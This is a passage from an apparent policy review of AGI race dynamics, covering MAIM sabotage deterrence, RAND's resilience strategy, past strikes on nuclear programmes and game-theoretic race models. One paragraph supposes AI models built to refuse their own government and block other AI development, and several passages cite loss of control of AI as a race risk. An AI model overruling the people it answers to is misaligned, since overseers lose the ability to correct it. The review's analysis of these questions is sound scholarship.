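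Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, AI could shift the balance of power. A penalty large enough to deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Second, intentions change. A president might sincerely give up the pursuit of dominance but change their mind once it was within reach, or a successor might want it.

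However, the promise does not have to be completely convincing if the rival is uncertain about other things. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If the state's destruction counts as a loss of 800, the expected loss is 100, and China would attack to prevent it if attacking meant a loss of 60. If reassurance cut the last probability to 20 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 40, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. But if China were certain that the United States was about to gain the advantage, the same reassurance would only cut the expected loss from 400 to 160, and China would still attack.

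Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make domination difficult as well as unattractive. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. In Delaney's version, the models would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build new AI that lacks the same rule. China would need a way to check that no secret model lacked it. An AI that can overrule its own government in this way would also be risky if its rules contained a mistake.

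### AGI Rideout

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) starts from the observation that a state can make itself harder to defeat without asking its rival to believe any promise. The name recalls nuclear strategy, in which a force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire on the first warning.

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to build an AI industry that can keep working through attacks and disruption, and military capabilities that can counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces evolve. An adversary would then have less to gain from sabotage or from a sudden attack with new weapons, and American leaders would have more time to decide what to do. Frelinger and Mueller's aim is for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep its options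 open for a world with advanced AI, not to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

The strategy's main practical advantage is that the United States could start without China's agreement. It also does not depend on spies recognising a recursion or on leaders agreeing about when superintelligence will arrive. A July 2026 RAND paper makes the related argument that, if damaging AI incidents became common, resilience could give even countries that did not reach advanced AI first an advantage.

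But AGI Rideout would do little to stop another country from building an AI it could not control, which MAIM is also meant to prevent. Better defences might contain a modest accident, but a country could hardly rely on them to contain a superintelligence.

### Which targets should stay vulnerable?

Both RAND strategies would protect AI infrastructure from attack, while MAIM requires states to leave it exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. Mazarr replies that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. He argues that peace depended on each side knowing it could not win by striking first, and that MAIM would turn the threat of striking first into a policy.

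The two sides compare AI projects to different weapons. Mazarr treats a project like a missile submarine, which makes everyone safer when it is well protected. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it more like a missile defence system, which alarms the rival. A datacentre that runs a country's cyberdefences resembles the submarine, while one that is training a superintelligence resembles the missile defence system.

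Much of the disagreement disappears once governments separate these cases. Better protection for submarines, nuclear command systems, hospitals and power grids would reduce what a rival could gain from superintelligence without preventing anyone from sabotaging a recursion. Only protecting the largest AI development projects conflicts directly with MAIM. A government could therefore harden almost everything else and leave those projects open to inspection or interference.

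This division would be difficult to maintain, because the same chips can serve either purpose and a country may need its most advanced models for its own defence. Military planners would also find it hard to leave their country's most valuable datacentres exposed on purpose, especially if they suspected the other side was protecting its own.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a third possibility, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides its progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation against sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Because it would preserve the chance of an American victory, it would do the least to reassure China.

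### If the advantage is truly decisive

Resilience may fail in the very situation that makes a first strike most tempting. A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize has to be worth more than about 122. If the chance falls to 50 per cent, the figure is 1,020, and at 10 per cent it is 9,100.

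In the model's AGI race, no state has a second-strike capability. The state that falls behind loses everything if the leader controls its AI, and suffers the same catastrophe as everyone else if the leader does not, so waiting is never safe for the follower, however large its arsenal. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that governments in a winner-takes-all race might fear losing sovereignty more than nuclear war.

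The model assumes that the winner would dominate in every domain, so it cannot show that resilience would fail to prevent that dominance. Supporters of resilience reject the assumption. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, because the United States has a nuclear deterrent. This is reassuring only if the deterrent would survive whatever the leading country's AI invented.

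Time may be a greater problem than technology. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI made an adversary's research ten times as fast, the adversary could do research that would otherwise take more than a century while the United States built one submarine. Manufacturing would slow the adversary too, unless the new weapon was software.

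MAIM's supporters can say that this is why states should stop a dangerous project instead of trying to survive it. But if a decisive advantage could appear so quickly, sabotage might also come too late. MAIM has the clearest advantage over resilience when a recursion is fast enough to overwhelm a country's defences but slow enough for its spies to notice. Delaney makes a similar point about the forecast behind MAIM. If progress is too fast, China may not see it in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead.

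Some forms of resilience take much less time than others. Engineers can repair software within days and militaries can disperse mobile missiles within hours, but new submarines and power grids take years to build. Governments would have to start the slower projects before they knew how fast AI would advance.

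## What attacks on nuclear programmes show about sabotage

Nobody has tested MAIM, but states have been attacking each other's nuclear programmes since 1942. Like the states MAIM describes, the attackers wanted to stop a rival before it finished building something that would shift the balance of power. The attacks usually gained some time, but several targets then hid their work better, and at least one tried much harder to get the bomb.

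### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) used statistics to try to explain why states attacked some nuclear programmes and not others between 1941 and 2000. They defined an attack as a state's use of force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme, intended to delay the bomb. They also collected cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but did not carry it out.

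Sixteen attacks fit the definition between 1942 and 2007, most during wars. The Allies repeatedly struck a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German programme. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime attacks up to then, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

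Governments have come close to attacking nuclear programmes on many other occasions. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes Egyptian plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967 and a Soviet request in the 1970s for American help in attacking South Africa's programme. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute.

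A state was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. This rules out a calculation error in that result, but the explanation could still be wrong because there were so few attacks.

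Fuhrmann acknowledges that many measures of how difficult an attack would be, or how much it would harm the attacker, did not predict attacks. Individual cases nevertheless suggest that such obstacles matter. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because of the political consequences, although he thought the mission itself would be easy. Without these cases, the null results would be good news for MAIM, since they would suggest that a frightened state attacks whatever the obstacles.

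The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests differ widely, so a Chinese AI project would fit the profile of a target. An American project would fit less well, because every non-nuclear state on the list of victims was undemocratic. More importantly, the statistical study covers only targets without nuclear weapons.

Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts 70 operations from 1940 to 2023, using a wider definition that includes cyberattacks, killings of scientists and operations against nuclear-armed states. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s, though better detection of cyberattacks may explain part of the rise. Israel was the suspected attacker in many of the cases, so the trend may reflect Israeli policy more than how states in general behave.

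### China, 1963 to 1964

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme when China had no bomb and the American arsenal was overwhelming. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President John F. Kennedy feared that a Chinese test would be the worst event of the 1960s, and wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities.

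In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China or accept American action. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September a son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, a suspected reactor site, without China shooting them down. In December the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack.

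Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most thorough study of the options for attacking China's nuclear programme in April 1964. He thought an attack would delay the Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years, but that China would then probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also doubted that the United States knew where all the targets were. In an earlier study he had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, which made these risks hard to justify.

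On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to attack without provocation. He left open the option of attacking if war broke out for other reasons, and approved one more approach to Moscow, which failed. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Robert Johnson's doubts about the targets were justified. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and were watching Baotou, where they believed the plutonium reactor was. China's first bomb used enriched uranium. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson had been led to think China might never finish, had been producing suitable uranium since January. A successful raid on Baotou alone might not have delayed the bomb. The day before the test, CIA scientists still expected it "sometime within the next six to eight months".

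An attacker trying to stop an AI project could make the same mistake by destroying the largest datacentre while the important work went on elsewhere. American restraint in 1964 is weaker evidence against MAIM than it seems, because Washington had come to believe that the shift in power would be small. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to believe the opposite about superintelligence. But the president was also facing an election and determined to avoid a war with China, and an American president would have much more reason for caution today, because China has nuclear weapons.

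### Osirak, 1981

Israel first used covert sabotage against Iraq's nuclear programme. According to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israeli agents blew up two reactor cores in France in April 1979 before the manufacturer could ship them, and may have killed several engineers working for the programme. Iraq continued the programme, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy the larger of the two Osirak reactors, which was not yet running. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

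Reiter argues that the Iraqi reactor was a poor way to make a bomb, although Israeli leaders believed they had prevented a nuclear attack on their country. Estimates of the plutonium it could produce ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 kilograms (Israel), and even the most sophisticated bomb would have needed about 5. French technicians worked at the site every day, and to make enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times unnoticed.

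Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the raid on Osirak forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme. The study, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes Iraq's earlier effort as "directionless and disorganized". In September 1981 Saddam Hussein gave the new programme its own staff, money and a clear mandate. He committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and funding, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

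A US State Department assessment from August 1981 judged that Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in the bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021).

Supporters of the raid judge it by the final outcome. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that the attacks on Iraq and Syria delayed both programmes for much longer than the technical damage would suggest. France never rebuilt the reactor, and Iraq had no bomb when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991. But Iraq lost its programme because Saddam invaded Kuwait, was defeated and had to admit inspectors. If he had not invaded, the raid might have led to the Iraqi bomb it was meant to prevent.

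Saddam might also have expanded the programme without the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979, eighteen months before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon. This does not contradict Braut-Hegghammer's account, since an order is not the same as a functioning programme, but it makes the raid a less complete explanation of what followed.

There is clearer evidence that outsiders could see less of Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1981 attack. Before it, French technicians and international inspectors could watch Iraq's most important reactor. In 1991, American bombers missed several nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

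Israel's 2007 strike on Syria appears to have been more successful. Syria bulldozed the remains of its reactor and is not known to have built another, and few leaders condemned the attack. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the difference lies in how advanced the programme is. A state with only a rudimentary programme may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has influential scientists and officials who want to. States in between may or may not rebuild. This hypothesis is based on a handful of cases, but it is discouraging for MAIM because the American and Chinese AI industries are highly advanced.

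### Stuxnet

Software sabotage avoids the most obvious risks of an air raid. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010, to the United States and Israel. It attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed until machines broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

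Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of the Stuxnet worm. Losing a ninth of the machines for a year would reduce output by about 40 days' worth. Obama administration officials estimated a delay of 18 months to two years. That would make sense only if Iran would otherwise have expanded the plant much faster. Outside experts were sceptical of the estimate, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

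The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet's complexity favoured strong states over weak ones. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way into computers with no internet connection. AISI's tests on simulated networks suggest that AI has since made some of this work much easier, but an attacker would still have to learn how a particular site operates.

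Lindsay also thought that states find cyberattacks most attractive when they are afraid to use force openly. This makes the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder more plausible, since two nuclear powers would have good reason to prefer a cyberattack to a missile strike. But Stuxnet worked partly because Iranian engineers did not know they were under attack, so at first it could not have served as a warning to Iran's leaders to stop. Once the Iranians knew about the attack, they improved their security and continued the programme.

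Horschig goes further and says that Stuxnet encouraged Iran's nuclear efforts. That is hard to prove, because Iran had other reasons to continue, including an American army in neighbouring Iraq. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Sabotage may have gained time to negotiate, but the limits came from the agreement, and Iran began to exceed them after the United States withdrew in 2018.

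### The strikes on Iran since 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and killing its nuclear scientists and military commanders. The United States joined on 22 June. It dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran launched missiles at Israeli cities and an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June.

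Thirteen years earlier, Fuhrmann and Kreps had thought such an attack less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war against each other. But the two countries attacked each other directly in April and October 2024, so the June 2025 strikes fit their theory better than their forecast. They had also warned that Iran had learned from Iraq and Syria to spread its facilities out and might have others nobody knew about.

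Estimates of the damage varied widely. In an early assessment that leaked within days, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months. In July the Pentagon said the delay was probably closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran might be able to enrich uranium again within months.

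The greatest uncertainty was the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. With further enrichment, it would be enough for about ten bombs. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, so inspectors could not check how much of it had survived. The attackers had destroyed a great deal of equipment, but they knew less than before about the most important material, the enriched uranium.

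A state that relies on force may have to keep using it. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, though for reasons that went beyond its nuclear programme. In Norway, the Allies attacked the heavy-water plant several times and then sank the ferry carrying its remaining heavy water. In the earlier example of a shift in power, B preferred sabotage to war only if it did not have to repeat the attack too often.

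### When the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel attacked them. MAIM would require states to threaten nuclear-armed equals, and there is much less precedent for that. Some American officials wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the United States never launched one. In August 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities. China had been a nuclear power for less than five years and had a small arsenal, yet the Soviet Union did not attack, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether it ever meant to.

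Iraq is an exception. Although Israel had nuclear weapons, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, and missed. But a coalition was already bombing Iraq, so Saddam had less to lose than a government at peace.

States have been bolder with covert operations. Horschig mentions Russian hackers who targeted three American national laboratories in 2022, and alleged American interference with North Korean missile tests. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how much these operations achieved, but they show that nuclear powers will interfere with each other's weapons work by means well short of bombing. At least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes, according to researchers at Georgia Tech, who warn that such attacks can provoke a backlash.

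This evidence fits the view of those critics of MAIM who expect nuclear powers to hack each other but not to launch missile strikes. It cannot rule out missile strikes, because no nuclear power has yet faced a rival it believed was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Attacks on datacentres

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's Gulf datacentres in March 2026 are the closest physical precedent involving computers. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. The datacentres provided commercial cloud services. Iran attacked them in retaliation, and there is no public evidence that it was trying to stop the development of a more advanced AI model.

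A bank that rents computers from Amazon can often switch to another datacentre within hours or days if it has kept copies of its data. A company training a large AI model would find this harder, because it needs many thousands of connected specialised chips. An attack on a training site could therefore cause a longer delay than the attacks in the Gulf did. The company would still have its researchers, its algorithms and probably a saved copy of the model, so it would have more to rebuild from than Syria did after the 2007 attack.

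### What a delay would be worth

Nuclear programmes take many years, so a delay of some months rarely changes the outcome. Delays may matter more in AI. If an American company were six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and sabotage delayed it by a year, it would end up six months behind them.

Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, so it was not racing Iraq to build them. The United States and China, however, would each be trying to stop the other's project while running its own. The victim of an attack could not easily tell whether the saboteur wanted to prevent superintelligence or to build it first, and would have a strong reason to retaliate in kind. If both sides lost a year, neither would gain a lead and researchers would have more time to work on safety, which is what MAIM's supporters want, but if only one side lost a year, the sabotage would only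 change which country was ahead.

Horschig notes that the most successful operations came well before the target was close to a bomb. An attack at that stage is the hardest to justify, because the attacker has the least evidence of danger, and it is likely to draw the most condemnation. A government that waited for clear signs of an intelligence recursion would have a better justification, but it would be attacking a highly advanced programme, the kind that Braut-Hegghammer expects to recover fastest.

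These cases cannot show how often fear of attack stopped a government from starting a programme, because such a government would leave little trace in the record. Threats came closest to a visible success in the North Korean crisis of 1994. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk a war to stop the North Korean programme. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for two power reactors and fuel oil, and international inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a similar outcome, in which a threat of force leads to an agreement that outsiders can verify. The 1994 agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

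## When would a state race, attack or hold back? Models and simulations

None of the attacks on nuclear programmes pitted a nuclear power against an equal that was about to pull ahead permanently, so researchers have used other methods to work out what states would do. Some list the conditions under which a government would start a preventive war. Others set out the payoffs of racing and holding back and solve the game, and a team at RAND has officials and experts manage an invented crisis. All of them find that a government's choice depends heavily on how large an advantage it expects from being first, but they disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain it.

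### The conditions for a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that progress towards AGI continues and asked what governments would then do. A state might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for itself or deny them to a rival. Burdette and Demelash identified four factors in this decision: the expected shift in power, how well force would work, what the state would lose by using it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

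They judged the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating datacentres to make force less effective. RAND's resilience strategies include the same measures, but they conflict with what MAIM requires. The main drawback of an attack is the risk of a general war, which could cause the ruin the attacker was trying to avoid.

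A rival's expected behavior matters as much as its strength. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1946 and Britain did not, but the British government did not consider attacking American bomb plants, because it did not expect the United States to use its monopoly against Britain. China has much less reason today to expect that the United States would not use a lead in AI against it.

To start a preventive war, leaders would have to hold several of these beliefs at once: that the shift was decisive and irreversible, that an enemy bent on their destruction would exploit it, and that they could stop the shift by force without starting a general war. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They give no figure, and their framework does not show how much each condition matters, so "low" is an informed judgement and could still be a risk few people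 would accept for a nuclear war.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the more surprising conclusion that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM's supporters and Katzke and Futerman worry mainly about the trailing state, which would have to attack a nuclear-armed leader based on a forecast. A state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, and might have better weapons and defences to stop others from building it.

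The nuclear record gives this some support. Israel was the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The United States, however, let its monopoly end in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union.

### The danger of convincing leaders

If belief in AGI's power makes war more likely, people who warn governments about that power may be increasing the danger. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. He writes that they can either explain to leaders how much powerful AI might change the world, or say little and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive.

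Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no concrete evidence of it and no experience dealing with it. That would make preventive war less likely, but the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

Saying little would probably not keep leaders ignorant for long. Delaney expects China's intelligence services to follow American AI closely, so its leaders' beliefs should partly reflect what the technology can do. If they stayed sceptical until American models became overwhelming, they would be convinced at a very bad time, when power was already shifting rapidly and there had been no talks on how to handle it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues more hopefully that faster AGI development could bring clarity and enhance strategic stability. That seems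 right if AGI turns out not to be decisive, but if it is, clarity would give a rival better grounds for attacking.

Clark's choice also combines two messages, that the first country to build AGI may dominate the others and that nobody may be able to control AGI. A government that believed only the first would have a reason to race or attack, while one that believed only the second would have a reason to hold back and to want its rivals to do the same. Formal models can show what happens when a government believes both.

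### A prisoner's dilemma with a way out

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a benefit, *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

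The table gives one country's expected payoff. The last two columns use invented values: *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2.

| Choices | Expected payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| You alone accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 74 | 44 |
| Your rival alone accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 20 |

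When the shared cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each instead of 60. When the cost is 40, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do so too, since 60 is better than 44. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it should still accelerate, since 20 is better than −4. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. The prisoner's dilemma gives way to it when

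(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

The left side, here 0.3 × 80 = 24, is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not, before counting the danger. Cooperation therefore becomes easier if the country that comes second also benefits greatly from AGI, if accelerating adds little to the chance of being first, or if the danger is greater.

The countries also need less trust when the danger is greater. In this model, a country does better to hold back if the chance that its rival will hold back is above 24/*c*. This threshold is 60 per cent when *c* is 40 and 10 per cent when *c* is 240. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because it lets each government show that it is keeping to the slower pace.

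The two governments also have to agree about the danger. If one thinks *c* is 10 and the other thinks it is 40, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second will accelerate because it expects the first to. Persuading only Washington or only Beijing that AGI is dangerous would not stop the race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, and they list differing perceptions as one factor that could change their results.

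Their most questionable assumption is that a second hurried project adds no danger beyond that of the first, so a country whose rival is racing makes nobody safer by staying out. If a second project lowered payoffs by a further 30 when *c* is 40, joining the race would be worth −10 and staying out −4, so holding back would be better whatever the rival did. Some additional danger seems likely, because either project could produce an uncontrollable AI, but it is much harder to say whether that danger would outweigh the advantage of being first.

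The model also treats each country as a single player that directs its companies. This describes the United States poorly, because several private companies there are racing one another and might not slow down if the president wanted them to.

### Deciding again each year

Governments can revise their plans as AI develops, and repeated games often allow cooperation because a player can punish a rival that breaks a deal. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so Abraham and colleagues add a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each round, and a smaller payoff for each round in which it doesn't.

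Take the case where the shared cost is 10 and accelerating was always better. Suppose that in each round without AGI, both countries earn 5 if neither accelerates and 3 if both do, while a country that accelerates alone earns 8. Each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the promise is worth more than breaking it (105 against about 84). If the chance is 50 per cent, breaking it is worth slightly more (67.5 against 65).

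The threat of punishment can therefore sustain restraint while AGI seems far away, but it weakens as AGI approaches, because there may be no later round for punishment. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance that AGI arrives, but acknowledge that this chance may change over time. If it rises, governments that can foresee their agreement collapsing have a reason to break it before it does. The threat also works only if governments can detect when another speeds up development.

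### When sabotage is one of the choices

Neither country in that model can interfere with the other's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, gives the United States and China the option of sabotage. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but in the single-round game they sabotage each other, the outcome MAIM's supporters hope to avoid.

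Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, whose countries can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate in later rounds. Adding sabotage may explain the difference, since a state disabled in one round may be unable to retaliate in the next, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

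Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its developers intend. For example, if each country's race adds a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe every year, the risk over five years is about 40 per cent when both race and 23 per cent when only one does. In that case, a country can make itself safer by holding back even if it cannot stop its rival.

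The finding of mutual sabotage holds only if each side gains from sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does. This assumption is much more plausible for covert hacking than for missile strikes, as in the debate over MAIM.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow a race

In the coordination game, a large enough danger gives both countries a reason to hold back. The finance researcher David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan uses "preemption" in the economic sense of moving before a competitor. In the model, two states choose when to deploy AGI, and neither can attack the other.

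The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. *V* is the value of AGI, *π* is the chance that it is safe, *D* is the damage to each state if it is not, and *I* is the cost of deploying it. *S* is the follower's share of the benefits. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a state that stays out of the race suffers the catastrophe too. When a state compares leading with following, the damage cancels out. It will prefer to lead whenever AGI is worth more than

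*V*\* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

The damage does not cancel out in Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike, given earlier, because a state that waits expects continued peace, which Tan values at 0. The table compares the two thresholds when *I* = 10 and *S* = 0. In the nuclear columns, *π* is the chance of a disarming strike and *D* is the damage from retaliation.

| *π* | Nuclear strike, *D* = 1,000 | Nuclear strike, *D* = 10,000 | AGI race, any *D* |
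|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 122 | 1,122 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 10,020 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 90,100 | 100 |

If AGI is worth 100, has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and would cause damage of 1,000 if unsafe, a state that deploys it has an expected payoff of 90 − 100 − 10 = −20. If its rival deploys it instead, the state's expected payoff is −100. A rational government would therefore deploy an AI that it expected to do more harm than good, although both states would be better off if neither deployed it. Tan calls the range of AGI values in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 11 to 122, and it widens as the potential damage increases.

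Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would slow the race. It might convince governments that the damage would be greater than they had thought, but the amount of damage they expect does not affect whether they prefer to lead or follow.

The risk of disaster could even speed up the race if each government believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 per cent. If a disaster would cause damage of 1,000, the government would rather deploy an AI worth nothing, for an expected payoff of −110, than let the rival go first, for −200. This advantage of going first grows with the possible damage. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified developing AI partly by the danger of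 leaving it to others, though they cannot all be right about being the safest.

### How much depends on a certain rival?

The damage cancels out completely only if the rival is certain to deploy when the state does not. In the example, deploying was worth −20 and following −100, but if the rival also waits, the state gets 0, so it should wait if it thinks the rival is less than 20 per cent likely to deploy. If the damage is 10,000, deploying is worth −920 and following −1,000, so the state should wait unless that chance is above 92 per cent. A larger catastrophe gives a state more reason to hold back if it has any real doubt about what its rival will do.

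This largely reconciles Tan with Abraham and colleagues. In both models, a state that is sure its rival is racing should race too, however great the danger, but the greater the danger, the less trust a state needs for restraint to be attractive. Tan explains that his game starts with the race already under way and takes the opponent's acceleration as given, so it describes a race that trust can no longer stop. The United States and China have probably not reached that point, since the public evidence does not show China racing to superintelligence.

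Tan accepts that monitoring would help if it showed that a rival was still far from AGI, because the leader could then spend longer on safety. Near the end of the race, however, good information could be dangerous, because a trailing state that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy its own unsafe system first. Abraham and colleagues' repeated game similarly suggests that restraint is easiest to maintain early and hardest just before AGI arrives.

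### Does the second mover get nothing?

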